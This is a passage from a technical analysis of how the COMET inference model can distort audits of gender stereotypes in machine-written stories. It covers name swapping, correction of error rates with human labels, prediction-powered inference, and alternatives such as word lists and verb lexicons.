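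This result is weaker than it looks because men were the protagonists of 63.5% of the stories with a known gender. If the test set had the same mix, a program that always guessed "male" would have been right almost as often. The rise from 57% to 68% also doesn't show that COMET added gender information, because one classifier had a single sentence and the other had inferences from a whole story. COMET can make existing differences look larger, as in the example, but it can't add information about gender that its input lacks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that COMET might have introduced some gender bias.

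If an audit leaves names in, the readings part can be large, and then the choice of weights matters. The formula above averages the two groups' rates, but many economists use one group's rates as the reference. Suppose the model infers "caring" from 50% of women's cooking and 10% of women's repairs, but from 20% of men's cooking and 30% of men's repairs. The total gap is again 0.08. The different events explain the whole gap if women's rates are the reference, but with men's rates the events part is −0.02, so the different events seem to make the women less caring. The average is 0.03, which doesn't show that the two references give opposite signs.

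In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in real data. They asked how far differences in patients' condition on admission to intensive care explained the difference between women's and men's death rates. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part in 27 of 139 subsets of the data with linear regression, and in 76 with a pretrained transformer, a more flexible model. Only 2 of the reversals with linear regression and 19 with the transformer were statistically significant at the 5% level. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the results for both reference groups. This problem disappears when the inference model's rates are the same for women and men, which is another reason to remove names.

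### Bias from the scoring step

Even with a perfect inference model, an audit could measure a false gap, because the word vectors used to score the inferences also contain gender associations. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) describes an indirect form of this bias, between words that don't refer to gender. In the word vectors it examined, "receptionist" and "bookkeeper" were much closer to "softball" than to "football", possibly because both jobs and softball are associated with women.

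The same thing could happen with an audit's appearance list. Suppose 60% of the inferences about women are "caring" and 40% are "handy", with the reverse for men, and readers would agree with all of them. If "caring" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the appearance words and "handy" has 0.15, the women score 0.21 for appearance and the men 0.19. The audit would show an appearance gap that comes from a real difference in how often women and men are described as caring or handy, although none of the inferences is about anyone's looks.

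Newer vectors, which depend on the surrounding sentence, don't necessarily solve this. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) tested whether BERT's vectors for professions reflect explicit information about a person's gender. A program that predicted gender from these vectors was right for 82.55% of sentences that matched occupational stereotypes but only 43.71% of those that went against them, which is worse than guessing. For men in stereotypically female jobs, it was right 40% of the time. The stereotype evidently influenced the vectors more than the sentence did.

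### Errors in who gets counted

The coreference model determines which characters the audit includes, so its errors can change the shares *p*. Suppose 1,000 events involve women and 1,000 involve men, in the same proportions as before. If the coreference model loses a quarter of the events that go against the stereotype, the audit keeps all 600 of the women's cooking events but only 300 of their 400 repairs, and all 600 of the men's repairs but only 300 of their 400 cooking events. Women now seem to cook in 67% of events and men in 33%. The gap would rise from 0.02 to 0.033 even with readers' own inferences, and from 0.08 to 0.13 with the inference model's.

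In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of SpanBERT, the coreference model in Huang and colleagues' audit, on sentences about two people. In one example, a counselor tells a patient about "his" or "her" qualifications in psychology. They changed only the pronoun, not the person it referred to. The larger SpanBERT identified that person correctly for all four sets of pronouns ("he", "she", "they" and "xe") in 60% of the sentence templates, and the smaller one in 50%.

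These figures probably overstate the problem for a binary gender audit, because SpanBERT performed worse on "they" and "xe" than on "he" and "she", and because the test sentences are harder than most story sentences. But Gautam and colleagues found that bias differed between "he" and "she", and even between "him" and "his". Object pronouns were the hardest for every model. An audit could therefore lose more mentions of characters who are mainly acted on by others, who may more often be women.

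A more recent language model might make fewer errors overall but still treat women and men unequally. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), language models were less accurate on sentences with female names and pronouns than on those with male ones, while people were about equally accurate on both.

### Training text in common

GPT-2 and COMET both learned partly from ROCStories, but COMET may not have learned the same stereotypes from it. Sap and colleagues took only events from ROCStories for ATOMIC, not inferences, so if the stories often describe women as caring, that description didn't reach COMET through ATOMIC.

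ROCStories affects which events COMET handles best. Because ATOMIC has blanks in place of unusual objects, COMET was trained on specific phrases about common activities but vaguer ones about rare activities. Its inferences may be more generic for rare activities, which could shrink some differences between events and enlarge others.

Two other links between the models could matter more. Mechanical Turk workers wrote both ROCStories and the inferences in ATOMIC, so the two groups of workers may have had similar stereotypes. GPT-2 and the language model behind COMET also both learned from large amounts of ordinary text. If GPT-2 learned that women cook and COMET learned that cooks are caring, GPT-2 will write more cooking events for women, and COMET will infer "caring" from them. This would make the events part of the gap large. The gap would be partly real, because the women in the stories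 do cook more, but COMET's inferences would not be independent evidence that readers find these women more caring.

Differences in spelling and style could also affect comparisons between machine-written and human stories. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, informal spelling and broken punctuation to 3,822 responses related to stereotypes and had four language models judge them for bias. The changes turned neutral judgments into biased ones far more often than the reverse (up to 120 times as often). Nobody seems to have run this test on COMET. If COMET has a similar weakness, an audit could misjudge stories by Reddit users, who probably make more typos than GPT-3.5. The measured gap between female and male characters would change only if typos were more common in text about one gender or affected COMET's inferences about the two genders differently.

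### Could a stereotyped model be the right instrument?

So far, this analysis has treated any departure from readers' inferences as an error, which implies that a model should infer stereotypes when readers do. An auditor who wants to know what impression a story leaves could argue that COMET's stereotypes are useful, because a model without them would miss inferences that readers make.

Psychological evidence supports this argument. In *Stereotypes and Tacit Inference*, Dunning and Sherman (1997) showed 40 Cornell University students a series of sentences, including 12 ambiguous ones about a woman or a man. In one, the person was not surprised by their maths score in the SAT, a US college admissions test. Afterwards, the students had to pick out the exact sentences they had seen from a list that included altered versions. They wrongly recognised 29% of the altered sentences that fitted a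 gender stereotype, such as one in which Elizabeth's score was low, and 18% of those that went against one.

Students who scored low on a test of sexism made errors at almost the same rates (27% and 17%) as those who scored high (30% and 20%). The sample was small and mostly female, and false memories don't directly measure how often readers draw an inference. But the experiment suggests readers' inferences about the same event can differ by gender, even among readers who reject sexist views.

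Rashkin and colleagues write that they meant their forerunner of COMET to model "stereotypical intents and reactions". They seem to use "stereotypical" to mean typical rather than prejudiced, but a model of what people usually assume will include some prejudices.

The argument works only if the model's rates are close to those of the relevant readers. There are several reasons to doubt that COMET's are:

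- **The workers didn't know anyone's gender.** They wrote about "PersonX", so ATOMIC doesn't record how their answers would have changed for a woman or a man. An anonymised audit also leaves this out. If readers in the worked example inferred "caring" 5 percentage points more often for women, their gap would be 0.07. The anonymised model's 0.08 would then be nearly right, but only because it exaggerates one effect and omits another.
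- **COMET always answers.** Dunning and Sherman criticised an earlier experiment for asking people to interpret a sentence, because they might not have drawn any inference unprompted. ATOMIC's workers were in the same position, and COMET generates a character trait for every sentence, including many that would leave a reader with no impression of the character.
- **The most common answer isn't the only one.** Suppose 30% of readers describe a cook as caring, more than give any other answer, while 20% describe a repairer as caring and 40% as handy. A model that had learned these percentages perfectly would still generate "caring" for every cook and "handy" for every repairer under greedy decoding. It would measure a gap of 0.20 where readers have a gap of 0.02. Generating more phrases reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee the right proportions.

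Readers' judgments can also run opposite to gender stereotypes. Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, gave people short descriptions of employees, such as a supermarket manager, that differed only in job and gender. People rated the women as slightly more assertive and independent than men in the same jobs (3.08 versus 2.92 on a five-point scale in one experiment, 3.53 versus 3.37 in another). A later experiment suggested that they did so because they assumed the women had chosen to work. A model that added a traditional stereotype to every inference about a woman would get such cases wrong.

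Whether a stereotyped model is a good instrument therefore depends on what the audit is supposed to measure.

An auditor measuring **events** wants to know whether women and men do different things in the stories. The traits COMET infers for cooks are then irrelevant, and any stereotype in them distorts the result. In the worked example, women cook 20 percentage points more often than men, whether the trait gap is 0.02 or 0.08. The auditor could count the activities directly, but would need another method to group thousands of different sentences into activities.

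If the aim is to measure **readers' impressions**, a model that shares readers' stereotypes works better than one without them, provided that it matches how strong and common those stereotypes are among readers. Auditors also have to specify which readers they mean, because a model that matches American Mechanical Turk workers might be wrong about Indian readers or children.

Neither events nor impressions are enough to measure harm. In another of Eagly and Steffen's experiments, people saw homemakers of either gender as caring and not very assertive, and employees of either gender as the opposite. Eagly and Steffen concluded that people believe women are more caring partly because they see more women in caring roles. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports on a newer comparison of countries, co-written by Eagly, which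 found that the belief that women are kinder and more caring was stronger where a larger share of women worked in fields such as teaching.

If fiction affects people in the same way, stories in which women do most of the cooking could strengthen a stereotype even if readers judge male and female cooks alike. Auditors who dismissed the events part as a mere difference in activities would then miss the harm. But these studies are about roles people see in real life, and the comparison between countries can't show which way the influence runs. Neither COMET audit of machine-written stories measured how the stories affect readers' beliefs, so a gap of any size, even one free of contamination, is only indirect evidence of harm.

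## How can an auditor detect and correct the distortion?

An auditor can correct COMET's exaggerated readings of activities by having people judge a sample of the same stories. Cheaper remedies address narrower problems. Removing or swapping names stops gender itself from changing COMET's inferences, and a comparison with human-written stories can cancel a bias that affects both sets equally. Neither COMET audit of machine-written stories used human labels to correct its results.

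### Anonymisation

Anonymisation works only if the program finds every name and pronoun. To check for leftover clues, Huang and colleagues trained the classifier that guessed the protagonist's gender from a single anonymised sentence, and it was right 57% of the time. It used logistic regression on word counts, a much weaker method than BERT, which was right 68.15% of the time when given COMET's inferences about a whole story.

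The longer input alone could explain much of the difference. If guesses from five sentences were independent and each were right 57% of the time, a majority vote would be right 63% of the time, even without BERT or COMET.

Huang and colleagues don't say whether they balanced either test set, or which stories the 57% comes from. If both sets were half female, both classifiers did better than guessing. If the sets had the natural mix, always answering "male" would be right for 63.5% of GPT-2's stories and 57.5% of the human-written ones. In that case, the first classifier did no better than always answering "male", and BERT did better by less than five points. With a test set of 570 stories, a tenth of the total, the standard error would be about two points, so BERT's lead would be barely distinguishable from chance.

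For a fairer check, an auditor would train the same classifier on the same stories twice, once on the anonymised text and once on the inferences, and report both results next to the "male" baseline. Word counts are useful here because logistic regression gives each word a weight. If the words with the largest weights include "she" or "pregnant", the anonymised text still reveals gender directly. If they are words like "cooked" and "football", the classifier is using differences in what the characters do. Anonymisation should leave those differences in because the audit is supposed to measure them.

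### Swapping names and pronouns

In a name swap, the auditor switches the gender of the men and women in the audited stories, then compares COMET's inferences for the two versions. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) sets out the principle that an unbiased model should produce the same output for both members of a matched pair. The audited stories are better for this than test sentences because a model's response to a name may depend on the event.

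The table applies this to the invented model from the previous section that infers "caring" 5 percentage points more often for women.

| | Original | Swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories written about women | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.365 |
| Stories written about men | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.285 |
| Gap | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Swapping the gender in each story changes its score by 0.05. This part of the gap comes from COMET's different inferences about the same event, and averaging the scores of the two versions removes it. The remaining gap of 0.08 is the same as after anonymisation and still includes 0.06 from COMET's exaggerated inferences about cooking.

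Averaging has one advantage over anonymisation, which is that it changes "her boyfriend" to "his girlfriend" instead of "CharacterA", so COMET's input still shows that the two are a couple.

However, swaps are hard to automate. Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that swapping words from a dictionary can produce ungrammatical text and misses any word that isn't in the dictionary. In English, "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". Some swapped stories also make little sense, such as one in which a man gives birth, and COMET's inferences may then change because the event is odd.

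Names differ in more than gender, so the auditor can replace them with codes when swapping the gendered words. In an example from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". An auditor who keeps the names should also swap female names for other female names as a control.

### Comparing with human-written stories

Huang and colleagues also ran their audit on human-written stories with the same titles as the generated ones. If COMET had added the same amount to the gap in both sets of stories, the difference between the gaps would be correct. But COMET's bias may not cancel out if the two sets express a stereotype through different activities.

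Suppose women in the machine-written stories cook more than men, as before. Suppose also that in the human-written stories, women comfort a friend in 55% of their events and repair something in 45%, and that the percentages are reversed for men.

| | Readers | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| "Caring" inferred from cooking | 30% | 50% |
| "Caring" inferred from comforting | 60% | 60% |
| "Caring" inferred from repair | 20% | 10% |
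| Gap in the machine-written stories | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gap in the human-written stories | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The inference model makes the machine-written stories look more stereotyped than the human-written ones, although readers would find them less stereotyped. The same model is used on both sets of stories, but it exaggerates the stereotype about cooking much more than the one about comforting.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models judged whether other models' answers to biology questions were correct. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind and the other's put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. These judges were checking facts rather than inferring character traits,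 but the result shows that a grader's errors do not always cancel out when two sets of text are compared.

In the 2021 audit, the human-written stories averaged 44 tokens and GPT-2's averaged 37, so the human writers probably put more into each sentence. This could affect the comparison because COMET has trouble with sentences that describe several events. The human-written stories are a more convincing baseline if the auditor shows that the two sets have similar activities and sentence lengths. Even then, the comparison shows only whether the language model's stories are more stereotyped than people's, and both could be very stereotyped.

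### Retraining the inference model

An auditor could try to remove the bias from the inference model instead of correcting the audit's results. Mehrabi and colleagues ran ConceptNet's statements through their sentiment and regard classifiers, kept only the neutral ones and retrained COMET on them. Mechanical Turk workers then judged about 1,000 statements from each version. The table shows the percentages they considered neutral and valid.

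| Category | Neutral: original | Neutral: retrained | Valid: original | Valid: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 30.1 |
| Religion | 43.5 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| Gender | 56.4 | 58.9 | 63.9 | 60.3 |
| Profession | 57.0 | 62.2 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| Overall | 55.8 | 60.5 | 55.8 | 49.9 |

Overall, validity fell by 5.9 percentage points and neutrality rose by 4.7, with the smallest gain for gender. The neutral share rose even less on the automatic measures, from 62.6% to 63.2% for sentiment and from 78.2% to 78.6% for regard, but the differences in sentiment between religious groups grew.

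The gain may have been small partly because the filter missed many biased statements. In an earlier test on ConceptNet, the regard classifier missed 30% of the statements that people considered prejudiced and 56% of those they considered favourable. The sentiment classifier missed even more.

The experiment used the ConceptNet version of COMET, and the same filter would work poorly for the ATOMIC version. An audit needs COMET to generate words like "caring" and "rude", but a filter that keeps only neutral statements would remove them. A filter that removed only statements about social groups would miss the problem, because an ATOMIC entry that describes PersonX as caring because they cooked dinner doesn't mention a group.

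Huang and colleagues suggest data augmentation as a possible remedy. This usually means adding a gender-swapped copy of each training sentence so that the model learns from both versions equally. But ATOMIC's events already use the placeholder "PersonX", so there would be little to swap.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

The auditor can measure COMET's errors directly by asking people whether they would infer a trait from each event in a sample of the audited events. In 1978, the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model judges, and it would work the same way for COMET.

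The formula needs two error rates. For the trait "caring", sensitivity is how often the model infers it when readers do, and specificity is how often the model doesn't infer it when readers don't. The observed rate combines correct inferences and false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate, meaning the rate among readers, gives

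$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose COMET infers "caring" from 34% of women's events and 26% of men's, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for both groups. The corrected rates are 0.24 / 0.7 = 0.343 for women and 0.16 / 0.7 = 0.229 for men. The correction widens the gap from 0.08 to 0.114 because equal error rates had made it look smaller. But if the specificity for women is only 0.84, their corrected rate is 0.18 / 0.64 = 0.281 and the corrected gap is 0.053, less than half as large.

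Even after anonymisation hides gender from COMET, its error rates can differ between the two groups because the groups do different things, so it may not be safe to use the same rates for both. In the cooking and repair example, suppose the model and readers agree on as many individual events as their rates of "caring" inferences allow. All the false alarms then come from cooking, which women do more, and all the missed inferences come from repairs, which men do more.

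| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.75 | |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.89 | |
| Observed rate | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Separate error rates recover the readers' gap exactly. Pooled rates (0.80 and 0.87) produce a gap six times too large, which is worse than no correction. Fiedler found the same problem in the biology data. For one judge, correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, compared with 12.7 points before correction and a true lead of 4.8.

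Using separate error rates didn't make that comparison reliable either. The estimated difference was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 percentage points. The interval is so wide because the formula divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the truth. For Gemma's answers, this judge's J was only 0.09, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any sampling error by about 11. Fiedler recommends reporting each group's J, and the difference between them, before relying on a corrected comparison.

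The formula can also fail in more ordinary ways:

- Too few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.
- A model that never infers a trait gives the formula nothing to correct. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic checker flagged no defects, so the correction found none, although human reviewers had confirmed 23. Similarly, if COMET never generates "bossy", the formula can't estimate how often readers would.
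- The units must match. *Catching One in Five* also warns against using a sensitivity measured for one unit to correct a rate measured for another. An auditor can't use error rates for sentences to correct a rate for whole stories.

The auditor also needs many labels. In an example by Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 0.3, about 200 labels give a 95% interval just under 0.1 wide. Even for a single group, this interval is wider than the 0.08 gap the auditor wants to check.

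Lee and colleagues also worked out when this correction is more precise than ignoring the model and estimating the rate from the human labels alone. If readers infer a trait from a quarter of events, and sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 88%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, was accurate enough. COMET probably isn't either, because over a third of its inferences didn't fit the story when Gabriel and colleagues tested it.

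### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average over all the data and add the average difference between the human labels and the model's predictions in a labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

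Here *f* is the model's prediction, *N* is the number of unlabelled events, *n* is the number of labelled ones and *y* is the human label. The auditor applies the formula to women and men separately. The table gives an invented example.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all events | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Model, labelled sample | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Readers, labelled sample | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
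| Corrected estimate | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

For women, the estimate is 0.34 + (0.27 − 0.35) = 0.26. The human labels alone give a gap of 0.04, but the model's rates show that the sample happened to have a somewhat higher share of caring women and a lower share of caring men than the full set, which the correction adjusts for.

The estimate is right on average, however biased the model is. The model's quality affects only the estimate's precision, because the width of the confidence interval depends mainly on how much the differences between labels and predictions vary. In six applications, from counting spiral galaxies to measuring deforestation, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 15% to 60% fewer labels to detect an effect than they would have needed using human labels alone.

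With a poor model, the original method can be less precise than an estimate from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the model's predictions according to how useful they are. In the cooking example, if the predictions match readers' labels as often as possible, the original method needs about 20% fewer labels for women than the human-only estimate, and the weighted version needs about 40% fewer. If they match only by chance within each kind of event, the original method needs twice as many labels as the human-only estimate, while the weighted version gives the predictions almost no weight and needs about the same number.

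*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples, if the labelled items are a random subset of the data. The original method also avoids dividing by a small J. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted version gave the right sign but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, so a very poor judge can still lead to large errors.

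The method depends on how the auditor chooses the sample:

- The labelled events must be a random sample of the audited ones. Labels for ROCStories can't correct an audit of GPT-2's stories, and easy or striking examples can't stand in for a random selection. If the sample overrepresents some kinds of event by a known amount, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight it.
- The auditor must not train or adjust the inference model on the same labels, because its errors on those events would then be unusually small. For auditors who want to use the labels for both purposes, Zrnic (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offers a modified method.
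- Sentences from one story aren't independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers. An auditor can do the same with whole stories.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula when the labelled sample comes from a different dataset, because it remains valid even if the trait is more common in one dataset, as long as the model's error rates are the same in both. COMET's error rates would often differ. In the cooking example, they depend on how much the characters cook, so a set of stories with more cooking has different error rates.

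Prediction-powered inference also works for medians, which Huang and colleagues used, and for regressions in which the model predicts the outcome. The film study's regression instead had gender as the outcome and the inference model's scores as the explanatory variable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used simulations to test four correction methods for such problems. Only their own maximum-likelihood method handled both random and systematic errors, whether the classifier measured the outcome or an explanatory variable. They also reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found that only one had applied any correction of this kind.

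### The labellers' own stereotypes

Correcting COMET's results with human labels aligns them with the labellers' judgments, which may also be stereotyped. Field and Tsvetkov warn in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias* (2020) that people's judgments of social bias can be unreliable. If labellers call cooks caring because they associate cooking with mothers, the corrected gap will include that stereotype.

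As with COMET's own stereotypes, whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor who wants to know what impression the stories leave should show labellers the original text. To find out whether the characters behave differently, the auditor can give half the labellers a story about Tina and the other half the same story about Tom. The difference between their answers shows how the labellers respond to gender, and averaging the answers removes that response from the gap. Averaging doesn't remove stereotypes about the activity itself, just as swapping names doesn't remove them from COMET's inferences.

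The labelling form should include a "no impression" option and shouldn't display COMET's inference. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its form showed labellers the automatic judge's verdict, which pulled their answers towards it.

Several people should label each story, because they will often disagree. In a study by Mehrabi and colleagues, workers judged whether COMET's statements were valid common sense, and their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

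### A protocol in order of cost

An auditor could work through these steps and stop when the evidence is strong enough to support the intended claim. Retraining isn't among them because its gains so far are small, and a retrained model would need the same checks.

1. Anonymise the stories and search for leftover gendered words. Train one classifier on the anonymised stories and again on the inferences, and report both accuracies next to the share of the larger group.
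2. Run COMET on the original and gender-swapped versions of a few hundred stories. If the inferences change more than they do between two female names, use the anonymised text or average the two versions.
3. Audit human-written stories for the same prompts. Compare the activities and sentence lengths in the two sets before treating the human gap as a baseline.
4. Have people label a random pilot sample of perhaps 100 events for each gender. Estimate sensitivity, specificity and J separately for women and men. A low J, or a clear difference between the groups, means that the uncorrected gap is unreliable.
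5. Label a larger random sample and apply the weighted version of prediction-powered inference to each group. Include stories whose protagonist's gender the program couldn't identify, and ask the labellers to identify it, since the correction can't otherwise account for stories that the audit dropped.

The last sample needs to be larger when the gap is smaller. In the cooking example, measuring the gap of 0.02 to within 0.02 would take about 3,600 labelled events per gender with human labels alone, or about 2,200 with the weighted method. For a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, like the appearance gap in GPT-3.5's stories, about 770 labelled stories per gender would be enough to measure it to within 0.1, even without COMET.

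## How does the approach compare with word lists and language-model judges?

The main alternatives to COMET for finding stereotypes in a story are counting words from a list, looking up what each verb implies about power, training a model to write out the stereotype that a text implies, and asking a large language model for a verdict. The table gives illustrative results for the sentence "He guided her into the parking space" to show how much the output differs between methods. The sentence is based on Huang and colleagues' example of implicit bias, in which a man guides a woman into a parking space unasked.

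| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Word list | no match, or one match for "guided" |
| Verb lexicon | he has more power than she does |
| COMET | he is helpful, and she feels grateful |
| Model trained to state stereotypes | "women can't park", or nothing if it classes the sentence as harmless |
| Language model as judge | an answer to whatever the auditor asks, such as whether she seems capable |

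### Counting words

Huang and colleagues used word lists within a COMET audit, counting LIWC categories in COMET's inferences about motives. Counting words in the story itself removes the inference model and its bias from the audit.

*Once Upon a Bias* is the largest recent example. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues had 16 language models write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son. They varied the narrator (12 roles, such as grandmother or teacher) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). They kept 62,873 stories and counted the words in them that appear in published psychological dictionaries. "Agency" covers initiative and assertiveness, and "communion" covers warmth and concern for others. The last column adjusts for model, country and narrator.

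| Category | Daughters, per 1,000 tokens | Sons, per 1,000 tokens | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The career result looks large, but it is based on only 320 matches because the career list has just eight words. The results for agency and communion are much more reliable. Each went in the same direction for all 35 countries. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance shifted from communion towards agency for sons, although for one model the shift could be due to chance.

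These differences are too small to notice in a single story. At 150 words per story, sons get about one more agency word in every two or three stories and one fewer communion word in every two.

Three people compared 50 pairs of stories to test whether the word counts match what readers notice. The stories in each pair had the same model, narrator and country, but one was for a daughter and the other for a son. The raters judged on a five-point scale which story emphasized each quality more. They largely agreed (0.76 to 0.80 for the four qualities below, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The table shows how well the difference in word counts correlated with their median rating.

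| Quality | Rank correlation with raters |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion is clearly above zero. The higher number of agency words in stories for sons is therefore solid evidence of a difference in vocabulary, but weak evidence that readers would find those stories more assertive. A writer can show a girl solving a problem without using any word on an ability list. Stories also contain only about five agency words each, so a single word changes the count by about a fifth. The three raters were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, and other readers' judgments might match the counts better or worse.

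A word list can use some information that anonymisation removes before COMET gets the text. For example, it can count "boyfriend", whereas COMET gets "CharacterA" in place of "her boyfriend". But the list's counts combine all the characters, so "determined" adds as much to the agency count when it describes a dragon as when it describes a child. A COMET audit instead assigns each inference to a character.

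The bias of a word list comes from the choice of words. Communion words outnumber agency words in the stories for both sons and daughters, but this may only mean that the communion list covers more common words. A list also gives a word the same score whoever it describes, which avoids treating women and men differently but misses cases where readers do, for example if they admire a "forceful" man and dislike a "forceful" woman.

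### Looking up what verbs imply

The verb "rescue" implies that the rescuer has more power than the person rescued. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) presents a lexicon of such implications. Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,700 verbs for whether the subject or the object has more power, and 2,000 for agency, meaning whether the subject seems decisive and in control. "Implore", for example, gives the object more power, and "wait" suggests low agency. The workers saw placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that gender would not influence their answers.

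Unlike COMET, a verb lexicon can score the person acted upon. If women in a set of stories are repeatedly rescued, their power scores fall. But the lexicon can't detect that a scene is about parking, or that there is a stereotype about women and parking.

Sap, Prasetio and colleagues applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts from the same collection that Rashkin and colleagues later analysed with COMET's forerunner. They found the following, allowing for how much text each character had:

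- A character who scored one standard deviation higher for high-agency verbs had 61% lower odds of being a woman.
- For verbs that give the subject more power, the odds were 37% lower.
- For low-agency verbs, the odds were 32% higher.

These results held when Sap, Prasetio and colleagues controlled for genre, which Rashkin and colleagues did not do. Genre alone is therefore less likely to explain why COMET's forerunner linked men's motives to power, although the two studies measured power differently.

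The lexicon's main weakness is that it depends heavily on grammar. About 73% of the verbs give more power to the subject, and 78% suggest high agency. In the spaghetti story, Tina is the subject of most sentences about her, so she would probably score high for agency, even though a reader might see a woman working hard to please her boyfriend.

The labels are also uncertain. Two workers chose the same label only 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency. They rarely chose opposite labels, though. If the middle label counts as agreeing with either side, agreement rises to 96% and 94%.

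A fixed score also ignores context, so pushing a pram and pushing a rival score the same. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) adjusts each verb's score to its context before assigning it to a character. For *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), people labelled 300 verbs, each in three newspaper contexts such as "the firefighter rescued the boy". Real sentences make the labels more precise but also give the labellers clues to gender and occupation, which the placeholders had kept out.

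Other errors come from misidentifying who did what. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) reports a check of paragraphs about LGBTQ people that found no errors among the low-agency labels but several among the high-agency ones. In one case, the subject of "violate" was homosexual relationships, but the program labeled gay people as having high agency.

Researchers still use these lexicons. Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023) released *Riveter*, a program that combines them with coreference resolution to give each character an average score. *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (2025) examines what the program can and can't show about the couple from Greek mythology. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) translated 16,058 Wikipedia articles about battles, in 20 languages, into English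 and then ran Riveter on them.

Xia and Gomez-Zara also asked native speakers of English, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese to check 50 of the extracted subject–verb–object combinations in their own languages. Agreement on power and agency did not differ significantly between languages. A gender audit would need to test whether agreement differs between female and male characters.

### Writing out the stereotype

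COMET describes individuals, so an auditor has to infer the stereotype from thousands of its phrases. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) trained models to state the stereotype directly. Given the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", such a model should identify women as the target and state the implication that women are less qualified. It also classifies the text, for example as offensive or aimed at a group.

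The training data consist of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada, 82% of them White, labelled the posts and wrote out the stereotypes. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2, much as Bosselut and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT to build COMET.

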